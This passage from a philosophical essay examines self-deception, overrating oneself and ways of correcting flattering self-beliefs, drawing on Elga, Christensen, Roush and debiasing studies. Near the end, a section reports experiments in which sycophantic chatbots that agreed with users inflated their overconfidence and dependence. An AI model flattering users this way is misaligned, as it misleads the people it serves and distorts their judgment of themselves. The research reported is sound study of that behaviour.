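Amélie Rorty belongs to that tradition. She argues that responses such as trust and fear are useful partly because they work automatically. Somebody who weighed the evidence before every act of trust would be a poor friend. But Rorty also says that this automatic quality makes self-deception hard to contain. In her view, the main danger is that it becomes a stubborn habit and spreads to other subjects. She shares Clifford's worry about habits but does not accept his ban. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares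 self-deception with drinking, where an occasional gin and tonic does no great harm but a growing habit may.

Lisa Bortolotti defends some irrational beliefs on Clifford's own ground, arguing that they can help people gain knowledge. She calls a belief "epistemically innocent" if it brings a significant benefit of this kind that the person couldn't have had otherwise at the time. For example, a student who overrates her talent for maths might stay in a class that she would have left if she had judged herself correctly. She would be wrong about her talent but would end up knowing much more maths. Bortolotti argues that we should count what such a belief adds to a person's knowledge as well as what it takes away, but she doesn't claim that the belief is rational or well supported.

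Whether self-deception is wrong depends a lot on whether the person had an alternative. MacKenzie's comedian might have learned just as much by going on stage with a realistic view of her chances. If she couldn't have brought herself to do that, Bortolotti has a case for defending the comedian's false confidence. Jenkins's self-deception is harder to defend, because she used flattery and excuses to avoid learning how she sounded. The shipowner has no such defence, because he would have learned far more about his ship from an inspection than he did from his comforting belief.

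### Whether self-deceivers can help it

Even when self-deception does serious harm, we may not be entitled to blame the self-deceiver. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a case from Annette Barnes, in which a mother deceives herself into believing that her husband is not abusing their daughter because she can't bear to think he is a moral monster. Her mistake is harmful because her daughter needs her protection. But if the mother couldn't have avoided it, blaming her seems unfair.

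If she intended to deceive herself, as intentionalists would say, she is responsible for doing so. On Mele's account, her responsibility is less obvious, because she doesn't realise that her dread is biasing her.

Neil Levy argues that if accounts like Mele's are right, we should stop assuming that self-deceivers are responsible. As DeWeese-Boyd (2007) explains in *Taking Care*, Levy thinks we can expect people to guard against bias only if they have some reason to think they need to. They must realise that the subject is important and have some doubt about what they believe. The mother surely knows that child abuse is important, but if she has successfully deceived herself, she no longer doubts her husband and sees no reason to investigate. Levy would blame her if she had earlier suppressed doubts, as Clifford's shipowner did, but he thinks such cases are rare.

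DeWeese-Boyd replies with a "doubtless shipowner", who knows the ship's age and history of repairs but never worries about them. Levy would have to excuse this owner, but DeWeese-Boyd uses a test from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza to argue that he had enough control to be responsible. Roughly, a person has control if the process behind his behaviour lets him recognise good reasons to do otherwise in a suitable range of situations, and would lead him to respond to them in at least one. On Mele's account, an owner who expected a shipwreck to ruin him would have wanted better evidence that his ship was safe.

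This test seems too easy. An owner who would have checked the ship to avoid bankruptcy may still have had no idea, on the day it sailed, that he was being careless. DeWeese-Boyd makes a better point in a footnote, where he says that he double-checks his students' grades even when he is certain he entered them correctly, because the grades matter. Elizabeth Linehan similarly holds that the duty to examine our beliefs becomes stricter as the possible harm increases.

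Suppose the owner is 98% confident that his ship will arrive with her 300 passengers. On average, that still means

0.02 × 300 = 6 deaths

and he has an excellent reason to pay for an inspection. A mother who is 95% confident that her husband is innocent also has an excellent reason to find out. If Levy counts such small uncertainties as doubt, most self-deceivers meet his condition. If he means something stronger, people can have reason to investigate without being in doubt.

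An owner who never thinks about the danger is harder to blame in this way. DeWeese-Boyd calls him inadvertently negligent, borrowing the idea from Ronald Milo. The owner should have learned that greed and fear can distort his judgment, and that he needs to take special care when they might. Van Leeuwen compares self-deception to bad posture, which people don't intend but can notice and correct. DeWeese-Boyd adds that someone whose desire left him no control might be better described as "helplessly biased" than as self-deceived.

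Nelkin (2012) argues in *Responsibility and Self-Deception* that self-deceivers' responsibility is easier to explain if they are biased by a desire to hold a particular belief. On Mele's account, many motives can bias people, and Nelkin doubts that anyone could reasonably watch for them all. But a mother who catches herself thinking "I couldn't live with him if I believed that" has a warning to be careful. Nelkin also thinks the mother's responsibility depends on what she can do, not on how her biased thinking works. If she can recognise reasons for caution and act on them, she can be responsible even though the bias itself is automatic. This is a more sensible test than asking whether the bias would have responded to some imaginary threat. It assumes, though, that the mother notices what she wants to believe, and self-deceivers may hide that from themselves too.

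Galeotti doubts that control is the right test of responsibility. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she holds that self-deceivers typically have evidence that they are handling a question badly but fail to recognise it, and so fall below a standard that applies to them. When they come out of their self-deception, they see what they did wrong and feel ashamed. On this view, the mother is responsible because she had reason to see that she was explaining too much away. Galeotti says in *The Attribution of Responsibility to Self-Deceivers* that responsibility matters especially in politics, where a government might deceive itself into believing that its country faces an imminent nuclear threat.

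Shame alone would prove little, since a careful driver may feel terrible about an accident that nobody could have prevented. The stronger part of Galeotti's argument is that the evidence was already there. Van Loon makes a related point about how self-deceivers respond to evidence. If the mother finds a new excuse for her husband each time something worrying happens, she can evidently recognise that these events count against him, which is hard to reconcile with her being helpless.

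How much to blame her also depends on what facing the truth would have required. Barnes says we can criticise self-deceivers for a lack of courage when courage would have required neither superhuman effort nor a large sacrifice. If the mother is afraid of her husband and has nowhere to go, it might have required both. DeWeese-Boyd similarly thinks blame should depend on how serious the wrong is and how hard the self-deception was to avoid.

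Butler would add that everyone has some warning of this bias, because people constantly see others judge their own case too favourably. He finds it astonishing that anyone should think himself an exception. Levy could answer that this general knowledge doesn't tell us which of our beliefs are biased, and nobody can re-examine them all. But the shipowner only needed to check one belief, which 300 lives depended on and which was saving him the price of an overhaul.

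## Elga's problem: knowing that one overrates oneself

Someone who takes Butler's warning and admits that she is biased in her own favour may still not change her opinion of herself. In *On overrating oneself... and knowing it*, the philosopher Elga (2003) approaches this problem through his friend Daria, who believed in astrology and expected her star sign to make her particularly lucky over the next few weeks. He showed her studies finding that the position of the stars at a person's birth has no bearing on their personality or prospects. Daria agreed that the studies were significant evidence against astrology and that she had no comparable evidence for it. She said she still believed in it as much as before, because the belief made her happy.

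Before she saw the studies, Daria had been unreasonable in a more ordinary way. She wanted astrology to be true, so she paid more attention to predictions that came true than to those that failed. But she ended up with what looked to her like good reasons. After seeing the studies, she broke what Elga considers a basic rule of rationality, the evidence norm: we shouldn't hold a belief that conflicts with what we reasonably think our evidence supports. He asks anyone who doubts the rule to imagine arguing with someone who admits that your evidence is strong and that she has none of her own, but who doesn't change her mind however much more you produce.

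Elga condemned Daria until Taylor and Brown and similar research convinced him that most people overrate themselves. He had no reason to think he was different, so by the evidence norm he should have lowered his opinion of himself at once. He told himself "I'm not as good as I thought I was", but the effect vanished as soon as he had to make dinner, write a paper or see a friend. By contrast, he says he would automatically lower his estimate of how long he spends in lifts if he learned that people overestimate it. He concluded that he was breaking the norm even more than Daria was.

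### Three ways out

Elga considers three arguments that the research gives him no reason to lower his high opinion of himself. One is that the research is merely statistical, so it can't show that he is overrating himself in a particular respect on a particular day. He answers with the example of a pilot who learns mid-flight that altimeters tend to read too high. The pilot doesn't know that his own altimeter is wrong, but if he has been relying on it, he should lower his estimate of his altitude.

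This seems right, unless the pilot can check a second instrument. Likewise, someone who has just seen her exam marks has less reason to care how people in general misjudge themselves. But most people have no such check on how friendly they are.

Another argument relies on Dunning and colleagues' point that people judge themselves by their own standards. Elga accepts that this explains some of the results, but it can't explain why people overestimate how quickly they will recover from an illness, since everyone measures recovery time the same way.

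Someone who isn't a student might also object that the studies mostly used students. Elga replies that managers overrate their managerial ability too, and that 94% of college professors said they did above-average work. He knew of no studies of philosophers but suspected that they were especially prone to overrating themselves, because people tend to think they have weighed the evidence more objectively than their peers.

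Benoît and Dubra later added a fourth way out by showing that most people can rationally think they are probably better than average, so the 94% of professors may have made no mistake. The support for some of Elga's other premises has also weakened. He says that depressed people judge themselves more accurately, though he warns that the evidence for this is weaker. Dev and colleagues repeated the main experiment and found no sign of it. He also says that positive illusions help people get by, but Humberg and colleagues found that most of the apparent benefit went with thinking well of oneself, whether or not the opinion was inflated.

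Elga's problem still arises for anyone who accepts that she overrates herself in even one respect. For example, the students in Benoît and colleagues' second quiz experiment were overconfident on average. Any student who heard this and had no better evidence about herself should have lowered her estimate.

### How far to lower a self-rating

Elga doesn't work out how much lower his opinion of himself should be. Some invented numbers show that the correction can be surprisingly large. Suppose people estimate their percentile for some ability, meaning the percentage of people they are better than. Their estimates average 65, although their true standing averages 50. Suppose also that each extra point of self-rating predicts only 0.3 extra points of true standing. The best estimate of someone's true standing is then

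50 + 0.3 × (self-rating − 65)

| Self-rating | Best estimate of true standing |
|---|---|
| 95 | 59 |
| 80 | 54.5 |
| 65 | 50 |
| 30 | 39.5 |

A woman who rates herself at the 80th percentile should therefore expect to be at about the 54th or 55th. Subtracting the average inflation of 15 points would lower her estimate only to 65. She should lower it further because self-ratings are a poor guide to ability, so an unusually high one probably reflects a good deal of error. Even if self-ratings averaged 50, a rating of 80 would imply a true standing of only 59. For the same reason, someone who rates himself at 30 should raise his estimate.

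The formula suits people who know nothing about their ability beyond their own impression of it. If the woman rates herself at 80 because she has just beaten 80% of a large group in a good test, she has little reason to lower her rating to 54.5.

### Two states of mind

Elga's own solution is that he is of two minds. While he is thinking about the research, he lowers his opinion of himself. When he is deciding what to have for breakfast, or whether to shoot or pass in a basketball game, he doesn't exactly forget the research, but it stops influencing him. He suspects that the mechanisms that inflated his opinion of himself also cause this shift.

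Daria keeps her belief even while she is thinking about the evidence against it, but Elga would not. If someone interrupted a lecture he thought was going brilliantly and reminded him of the research, he would admit that it probably wasn't going quite so well. He persistently breaks the evidence norm and knows this about himself, but he stops whenever he notices that he is doing it.

This makes Elga more reasonable than Daria, and he claims little more than that, since he grants that his arrangement "isn't perfectly reasonable". But it doesn't excuse the unreflective state. Suppose the pilot lowers his estimate of his altitude whenever a colleague mentions faulty altimeters, but trusts the dial again when he comes in to land. He too would correct himself if reminded, but he makes the mistake exactly when it matters. Elga likewise makes most of his decisions in the unreflective state, when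 he ignores what he has learned.

If Elga is right about what causes his lapses, they look more like self-deception than absent-mindedness, because they keep favouring his opinion of himself. By contrast, someone who forgets on a Monday that the library is closed is hardly irrational, and she would be just as likely to forget that it had extended its hours.

Elga also compares his case to that of David Hume, who found that argument couldn't cure his philosophical melancholy but backgammon and merriment could. Hume's doubts were so sweeping that nobody could live by them. It is much easier to live with the thought that one misses more shots than one supposes, because one can pass more often. How much the unreflective state matters depends on the decision. A lecturer who thinks too well of his lecture for an hour does little harm, but a surgeon should be in the reflective state when she decides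 whether to attempt a difficult operation.

### The woman who said people are nicer than they are

Elga assumes that Daria really believes in astrology, but this assumption is open to doubt. In *Moore's Paradox*, Yudkowsky (2009) discusses a woman who told him that she believed people were nicer than they really are. Her remark resembles a puzzle that the philosopher G. E. Moore noticed. Suppose a man says that he went to the cinema last Tuesday but doesn't believe that he did. This could be true, because he might have gone and forgotten. His wife could say it about him without sounding odd, and next year he could say that he had gone but hadn't believed it at the time. It sounds absurd only when he says it about himself now.

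If he believes "I went, but I do not believe I went", then he believes he went, which makes the second half false. The sentence can be true, and he could perhaps believe it, but it can't be true while he believes it.

The woman's version is slightly different, in that she seems to think both that people are not very nice and that she believes they are. If she is right about what she believes, she has two opposite beliefs at once, as in the static paradox. Yudkowsky suggests a simpler explanation. She had found reasons why thinking people are nice would be good for her, such as benefits to her health. The idea of believing it gave her a warm feeling, which she mistook for the belief. The word "believe" encourages this mistake, since someone who says "I believe in democracy" usually means that they approve of it.

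This explanation is plausible, though she may only have meant that people are kinder at heart than they act. We could test this by looking at what she expected of people. If strangers' rudeness never surprised her, she probably didn't think they were nice. The same test applies to Daria. If she makes no use of her supposedly lucky weeks, perhaps she only likes the idea of believing in astrology. In that case she hasn't broken the evidence norm, but she is wrong about her own mind, as Funkhouser and Fernández think Don is.

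If Daria does believe in astrology, her position is odd in another way. "Astrology is true, but my evidence is against it" isn't about what she believes, and both halves could be true. Philosophers call her state epistemic akrasia, which means holding a belief one thinks one shouldn't hold. Some think it can be rational. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Self-Doubt* describes a pilot who calculates that she has enough fuel to reach a more distant airport, then notices that she is flying at 10,500 feet, where a lack of oxygen can impair people's judgment without their realising it. If her calculation was correct, perhaps she can rationally go on believing the result while doubting that her evidence supports it.

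Sophie Horowitz objects that the pilot would then have to explain how she reached a true belief without good evidence, and could only say that she was lucky. Daria is in a worse position because she hasn't even made a correct calculation. She would have to suppose that her wish to be happy led her by chance to a truth that the studies missed.

### Believing that one is reliably wrong

Thinking that one's opinion of oneself is somewhat inflated is different from thinking that one is usually wrong. *I Can't Believe I'm Stupid* (Egan and Elga 2005) distinguishes an unreliable faculty, which tracks the truth poorly, from an anti-reliable one, which tends to get things wrong. A compass whose needle might point in any direction is unreliable, while one that always points south is anti-reliable. The self-ratings in the example above are merely unreliable, since people who rate themselves higher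 are still slightly more able on average.

Egan and Elga prove that there are limits to how wrong people can reasonably think they are. Suppose Don is 90% sure that the referees misunderstood his article, and knows that he is this sure. He is mistaken only if they understood it, and he gives that a 10% chance. If q is the claim that they misunderstood, then

P(Don is confident of q, and q is false) ≤ P(q is false) = 0.1

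He therefore can't think there is more than a 10% chance that he is wrong about it. If he came to think he was probably wrong, he would have to think the referees had probably understood him, and he would no longer be 90% sure they hadn't. The same applies to a whole subject. Someone who is 90% sure of each of her answers to a hundred questions should expect about ninety to be right, so she can't also expect most of them to be wrong.

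Egan and Elga imagine a geologist who studies a colleague's record and concludes that the colleague is highly inaccurate about geology. That conclusion is reasonable until she discovers that the colleague is herself. They say she should then change her views on geology so that it no longer applies to her. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this leaves her without a reason to change, because she admits only that she used to be wrong. But if she formed her present views in the same way as her earlier ones, her record is evidence against them too.

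In *Epistemic Self-Respect*, Christensen (2007) agrees with Egan and Elga's main insight but thinks they wrongly assume that rational people are certain what they believe. He imagines psychologists telling him that he, like most people, probably has a slight tendency to think he is the Messiah, giving it a probability of about 1 in 10,000. Far more people have that tendency than are the Messiah, so even supposing that he has it, he should put his chance below one in a million. He can therefore rationally distrust a belief that he may have.

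He can't do this with a belief that he is confident he has. In another of Christensen's examples, he is 80% sure that tomorrow will be sunny and 90% sure that this is how confident he is. He also suspects himself of optimism, and thinks that if he is 80% sure of sunshine, the real chance is 60%. His confidence in sunshine should then be at least 0.9 × 0.6 = 54%, and at most 64%, which assumes that sunshine is certain in the remaining 10% of cases, so it can't consistently stay at 80%. Christensen adds that this has little to do with the belief being his own. If his wife were also 80% sure of sunshine and he knew it, he couldn't consistently dismiss her as an optimist either.

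In some invented cases, no opinion is stable. Suppose a device makes people believe that their brain is in a certain state exactly when it isn't. A wearer who believes her brain is in that state has reason to drop the belief, and once she has dropped it, she has reason to take it up again. Roy Sorensen recommends refusing to accept that one is in such a situation, however strong the evidence. Raleigh, in *A New Anti-Expertise Dilemma*, answers that people can sometimes work out that they are in one by reasoning alone, without any evidence they could reject. Flattering self-beliefs are easier to deal with, because the woman who lowers her self-rating from 80 to 54.5 doesn't change her ability by doing so.

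In *Second Guessing*, Roush argues that people must be able to believe they are badly unreliable, since otherwise they couldn't learn from finding it out. Her example is a witness who saw a murder, is 95% sure that John did it, and then learns that confident eyewitnesses tend to be overconfident. Suppose that witnesses who are this sure are right 70% of the time. She can believe both that she is 95% sure and that, when she is this sure, the chance that John did it is 70%. Roush shows that these beliefs are consistent as long as the witness isn't perfectly certain of her own state of mind. They are still awkward together, and Roush's rule is that the witness should match her confidence to how reliable she believes she is, which here means lowering it to 70%. Egan and Elga would also want her to lower it, so they and Roush disagree mainly about how to describe her state before she does.

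Roush argues that a rule like this doesn't lead to endless self-doubt, because each new correction needs new evidence. The formula describes people's first, uncorrected ratings, so the woman who came down from 80 to 54.5 shouldn't put 54.5 back into it. If she kept doing so, she would get about 47, then about 45, and eventually about 44. To correct herself again, she would need to know how able people who started at 80 and came down to 54.5 really are, and she almost certainly doesn't.

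Bommarito (2010), in *Rationally self-ascribed anti-expertise*, argues that for real people, unlike ideal reasoners, it can sometimes be more rational to think of oneself as an anti-expert. A driver whose sense of direction nearly always misleads him might do well to notice which way feels right and then turn the other way. Egan and Elga could say that once he does this, he no longer believes his feeling. But the feeling may be just as strong at the next junction, so it helps him to remember that he is usually wrong.

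### Whether benefits can be reasons to believe

Daria defended her belief by saying that it made her happy, and Elga dismissed that reason. Rinard (2017) would take it more seriously. In *No Exception for Belief*, she argues that we should judge whether beliefs are rational the same way we judge anything else, such as wearing a raincoat. If wearing a raincoat is rational exactly when it has the best expected results, then the same is true of believing something. By that standard, Daria's belief could be rational if it brought her enough happiness and led to few bad decisions. In *Equal Treatment for Belief*, Rinard says her view also has implications for positive illusions.

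Evidentialists hold that only evidence can make a belief rational. Many of them distinguish what we should believe from what we should get ourselves to believe. If a millionaire offers you a fortune to believe that the moon is made of cheese, you have an excellent reason to visit a hypnotist, but no evidence that the belief is true. Rinard thinks that her view has advantages over this one too. In *A Combinatorial Argument against Practical Reasons for Belief*, Berker (2018) objects that benefits and evidence don't combine as they would if both were reasons for belief. We may choose either of two equally beneficial actions, but when the evidence for and against a claim is equally balanced, we should suspend judgment rather than pick a side.

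Even if Rinard's view is correct, it would not excuse most flattering beliefs about oneself. The benefits would have to outweigh the harms, and the evidence that overrating oneself does much good is weaker than Elga thought. It is also hard to believe something for its benefits, because someone who notices that this is her only reason for believing it has grounds to doubt that it is true.

Other philosophers allow fewer exceptions. Syndicate's *Believing Against the Evidence*, a symposium on a book by Miriam McCormick, lists several beliefs that might give people's lives meaning, such as plane crash survivors' belief that rescuers will find them. The only one McCormick accepts without reservation is that human beings have a greater capacity for love and kindness than for evil, which is close to what Yudkowsky's acquaintance wanted to believe. Fogal (2024), in *Reasons and belief*, contrasts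 the view that benefits are themselves reasons for belief with pragmatic encroachment. On a common version of pragmatic encroachment, the stakes affect how much evidence a belief needs. That could explain why the shipowner needed better evidence than someone admiring his ship from the dock, but it can't help Daria, whose evidence points the other way.

Beliefs about one's own future effort may be a special case. An observer would have predicted that the doctoral student who threw her sherry wouldn't finish her dissertation within the year. The philosopher Berislav Marušić argues that someone in her position, insofar as finishing is up to her, can answer the question of whether she will finish by deciding what to do, rather than by predicting as an observer would. People do much the same when they sincerely promise something difficult. On his view, if she has good reason to finish, she may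 believe that she will, even though the evidence makes it unlikely.

Jennifer Morton and Sarah Paul make a more modest claim in their work on grit, or perseverance with hard projects. Such projects bring many setbacks, and someone who lost confidence at each one would give up too often. Morton and Paul argue that a person pursuing a hard project can reasonably demand stronger evidence than an observer would before concluding that she will fail. They think this need not break the evidence norm, because the evidence leaves some room for different standards.

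Neither argument applies to Ellen's past quizzes or Daria's stars, which no amount of effort can change. The arguments also cover only part of what the doctoral student believes. She controls whether she writes every morning, but not whether she is able enough to finish in a year. She may well be right to trust her decision over her record if she has made a plan and cleared her mornings, but if she has only announced her goal again at another party, she probably hasn't decided anything.

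## What corrects a flattering self-belief

Elga admitted that he overrated himself, at least while he was thinking about the research. Most people who hear about the bias don't admit this. For *The Bias Blind Spot*, Pronin, Lin and Ross (2002) asked 91 Stanford students to compare themselves with other students there on three good traits, such as dependability, and three bad ones, such as selfishness. Across all six traits, 79 rated themselves better than average. They then read that 70 to 80% of people do this, and said how they thought the most accurate measures available would rate them. Of the 79, only 24% thought the measures would rate them worse than they had rated themselves. Another 63% stood by their ratings, and 13% thought they had been too modest.

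Some of those who stood by their ratings may have been right. If the 91 were typical of Stanford, about 45 of them were better than most, so at least 34 of the 79 had overrated themselves. Only 19 admitted it, so at least 15 kept a mistaken rating even after being given the explanation. That number would be somewhat lower if students had different ideas of what makes a person dependable.

People readily accept the same point about others. In a survey for the same paper, 24 students rated how prone they and the average American were to eight common biases. On a nine-point scale, they gave themselves 5.31 and the average American 6.75. Pronin and colleagues call this the bias blind spot. They attribute it partly to vanity and partly to people usually being unaware of a bias while it is influencing them. If Don goes back over how he read the referees' reports, he will remember only thoughts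 about the article, though he would think a colleague doing the same thing was making excuses for a rejected article.

The finding has held up well. FORRT's *The Bias Blind Spot*, an entry in a register of replications, lists one by Chandrashekar and colleagues (2021) and records the outcome as mixed, but the blind spot itself was large, at a full standard deviation. The surprise was that people also thought themselves less prone to failings such as procrastination (0.34), where the original study had found no such difference. Chandrashekar and colleagues also told 621 Americans about the better-than-average effect, and 18% admitted to it. So did 9 of 43 students in a social psychology class in Hong Kong. (These figures include people who hadn't rated themselves above average.)

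### Arguing the other side

Telling people to be fair doesn't seem to help much. In 1984, Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston gave students with strong views on capital punishment two studies to read, one suggesting that it deters murder and one suggesting that it doesn't. Students who had been told to be as objective as possible still favoured the study that supported their view. Others were told to ask themselves at each step whether they would have judged the study the same way if its results had been the opposite. This largely removed the bias.

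Mele's account suggests that considering the opposite works because it gives people a second idea to test, besides the one they wish were true. Don could ask what he would think of equally detailed reports that praised his article, or of the same reports if they were about a rival's article.

The experiment was about politics and lasted one session, so it is only indirect evidence about flattering self-beliefs. Don could also do the exercise but raise only feeble objections to his own view. But having to produce the opposing case themselves may matter for people, since the debaters who spent an hour listening to the other side hardly changed their minds.

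### An hour of training

Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues (2015), in *Debiasing Decisions*, taught people to consider alternatives as part of a short course on bias. Volunteers in Pittsburgh either watched a half-hour video or played a computer game for about an hour. Players searched for a missing neighbour and had to make decisions on thin evidence. After each level, they found out how biased their own decisions had been and did some practice problems. In the first experiment, 243 people finished the session and 196 took another test eight weeks later. The table gives the size of the improvement since before the training, in standard deviations:

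| | Straight afterwards | Eight weeks later |
|---|---|---|
| Blind spot, game | 0.98 | 0.89 |
| Blind spot, video | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Favouring confirming evidence, game | 1.09 | 0.58 |
| Favouring confirming evidence, video | 0.38 | 0.26 |

These improvements are large for an hour of training, but there was no untrained group, so some of the gain may have come from taking similar tests repeatedly. The difference between the game and the video is more trustworthy. It suggests that people learn more from feedback on their own mistakes than from a lecture about common mistakes, although the game also took twice as long.

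The blind-spot result can also easily occur without people changing their beliefs about themselves much. People improve their score by saying that they are about as biased as everyone else, and they had just spent up to an hour learning that this was the right answer.

The test of whether people favor confirming evidence is harder to pass by saying the right thing, especially when they don't know they are being tested. In *Debiasing Training Transfers to Improve Decision Making in the Field*, Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge (2019) studied 290 business students in Paris who played the same training game. In a class that seemed unrelated, the students had to decide whether a racing team should enter a race. The case made racing look attractive, but students who compared two graphs could see that the engine would almost certainly fail in the cold. Of the students who hadn't yet trained, 72.2%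 chose to race, compared with 58.8% of those who had. Students who had trained six or seven weeks earlier did about as well as those who had trained within the last eleven days.

The students picked their own training sessions, so the two groups may have differed to begin with. But the gap remained when Sellier and colleagues adjusted for marks and other differences, and when they looked only at students who trained within a day or so of the class.

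The trained students kept much of their blind spot. On a seven-point scale, untrained students rated themselves 1.26 points less biased than the average person, and trained students rated themselves 0.85 points less biased. Neither study measured whether people came to think less highly of their talents or honesty, as a remedy for flattering self-beliefs would require.

### Keeping score

A written record of predictions tests such beliefs more directly. Suppose a store manager writes down, every quarter, his chance of finishing in the top half of the company's ranking. A common way to score him is to square the gap between the probability he gave and the outcome, which counts as 1 if he makes the top half and 0 if he doesn't. Lower scores are better. If he says 80% for ten quarters and makes the top half in four of them, his average score is

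0.4 × (0.8 − 1)² + 0.6 × (0.8 − 0)² = 0.40

If he had said 40% every time, it would have been 0.24. He also can't easily blame bad luck, because someone with a real 80% chance each quarter would do this badly in fewer than one in a hundred runs of ten quarters.

The managers in Huffman and colleagues' study got detailed results, yet many of them stayed overconfident. As far as we know, they had no record of their own forecasts to compare with those results. The record has to be in writing because memory is prone to flattering errors. The manager also has to look at it, since the Chinese students misremembered mock exam marks that they could easily have checked.

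Practice with clear, frequent feedback can make people's judgments more accurate, but the benefit may be limited to the kind of judgment they practice. Morewedge and colleagues cite research finding that weather forecasters, who get such feedback, judge the chance of rain very accurately but are overconfident about general knowledge. Similarly, a manager who learns to predict his ranking may still overrate his patience with his staff, since he gets no score for it.

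Our manager needs two and a half years to collect ten results. A series of tests without an answer key can help sooner, and such tests shrank the inflated forecasts of people who had earlier used a key. Paying people to remember bad news and warning them that they will be asked about it can also bring faster help.

### Taking criticism

Another approach is to make the truth less painful. The psychologist Claude Steele proposed that people defend a particular belief about themselves because they want to see themselves as good and capable overall. If so, reminding them of something else they value should make the belief easier to give up. Sherman, Nelson and Steele tested this in 2000 with a warning about caffeine much like the one in Kunda's experiment. Women who drank coffee found the warning more convincing if they had first done a short exercise about a value important to them.

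This result is interesting because the exercise gave the women no new information about caffeine. But they gave their opinions soon after reading the warning. Zimmermann's participants also took bad news seriously at first, and its effect had faded a month later. To find out whether affirmation corrects a belief for long, researchers would need to ask again after a similar delay. Schools have tried affirmation exercises on a larger scale, with mixed results, but mainly to raise marks, so those trials don't answer this question.

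Criticism also has to come from somebody. Rorty and Galeotti both look to candid friends and colleagues, and the blind spot gives a reason to, since other people can often see a bias that we can't. In a further experiment, Pronin and colleagues gave twenty pairs of strangers a bogus test of social intelligence. Chance decided which of the two got a high score and which a low one. In fifteen pairs, the one with the high score thought better of the test. These people then read about the tendency to do this and rated, from 1 to 7, how far each person's score had influenced his or her opinion of the test:

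| | Rating of own bias | Rating of partner's bias |
|---|---|---|
| Had the high score | 3.67 | 5.00 |
| Had the low score | 3.40 | 3.60 |

The people with high scores saw their partners' sour grapes clearly, while those with low scores were hardly more suspicious of their partners than of themselves. With only fifteen pairs, this is at best a hint that a friend may be quicker to notice Don making excuses for a failure than to notice someone taking too much credit for a success.

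Friends also have reasons to keep quiet. They may share the wish behind the belief, as Ellen's parents probably do, or soften what they say to be kind. The friend who told the doctoral student she would never finish got a glass of sherry in the face. Don could avoid much of this by giving the article and the reports to a colleague in another department without saying who wrote the article.

### Feedback that flatters

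People can also choose friends who tell them what they want to hear, as Florence Foster Jenkins did. Suppose Don thinks there is a 50% chance that his next article is good. A candid colleague praises nine in ten good articles and two in ten bad ones, so her praise should raise his confidence to 82%. A flatterer praises nine in ten good articles and eight in ten bad ones, so his praise should raise it only to 53%. Flattery does little harm to someone who allows for it, but if Don mistakes the flatterer for a candid judge, he will usually end up 82% confident even when the article is bad.

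Experiments with chatbots suggest that people do make this mistake. In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025), people discussed political issues with chatbots instructed to agree or disagree with them. Agreeable chatbots led people to rate themselves further above average on traits such as intelligence and empathy. People also thought the agreeable chatbots were unbiased and the disagreeable ones highly biased. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 800 people discussed a real quarrel from their own lives with a chatbot. Those whose chatbot took their side rated themselves 25% more in the right than those whose chatbot criticised them, and were 13% more willing to use the chatbot again. The experiment had no neutral chatbot, so some of the gap may be due to the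 criticism. In another experiment in the paper, flattering replies swayed people just as much when they were labelled as written by a person. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) let 500 people try an agreeable, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, and 54.6% chose to continue with the agreeable one. They tended to say that it understood them best, but were no more likely than the others to say that their choice gave the most useful advice.

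### People who already underrate themselves

About a fifth of the store managers were underconfident, so a company that told all its managers to lower their forecasts would make the underconfident ones less accurate.

A general warning can backfire. In the invented figures used for Elga's problem, someone who put himself at the 30th percentile should have expected to be at 39.5. If he hears about the bias and subtracts the average inflation of 15 points, he will put himself at 15, and his error will grow from 9.5 points to 24.5. Training could have a similar effect. Sellier and colleagues found that it lowered students' confidence in their decision about the race, even after controlling for which decision they made, so some who had chosen correctly may have become less sure than they should have been.

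Some remedies carry less of this risk because they can raise a person's opinion of himself as well as lower it. Someone who thinks he is bad at his job and considers the opposite has to look for signs that he is good at it. A manager who puts his chance of making the top half at 40% every quarter, and makes it seven times in ten, will see that he has been too gloomy.

People who put things off can lose out by underestimating their chances. Suppose Nadia's chance of getting the grant is 0.7. If she knows this, she will apply. If she reads about overconfidence and lowers her estimate to 0.6, she won't apply and will give up an average gain of 30 units.
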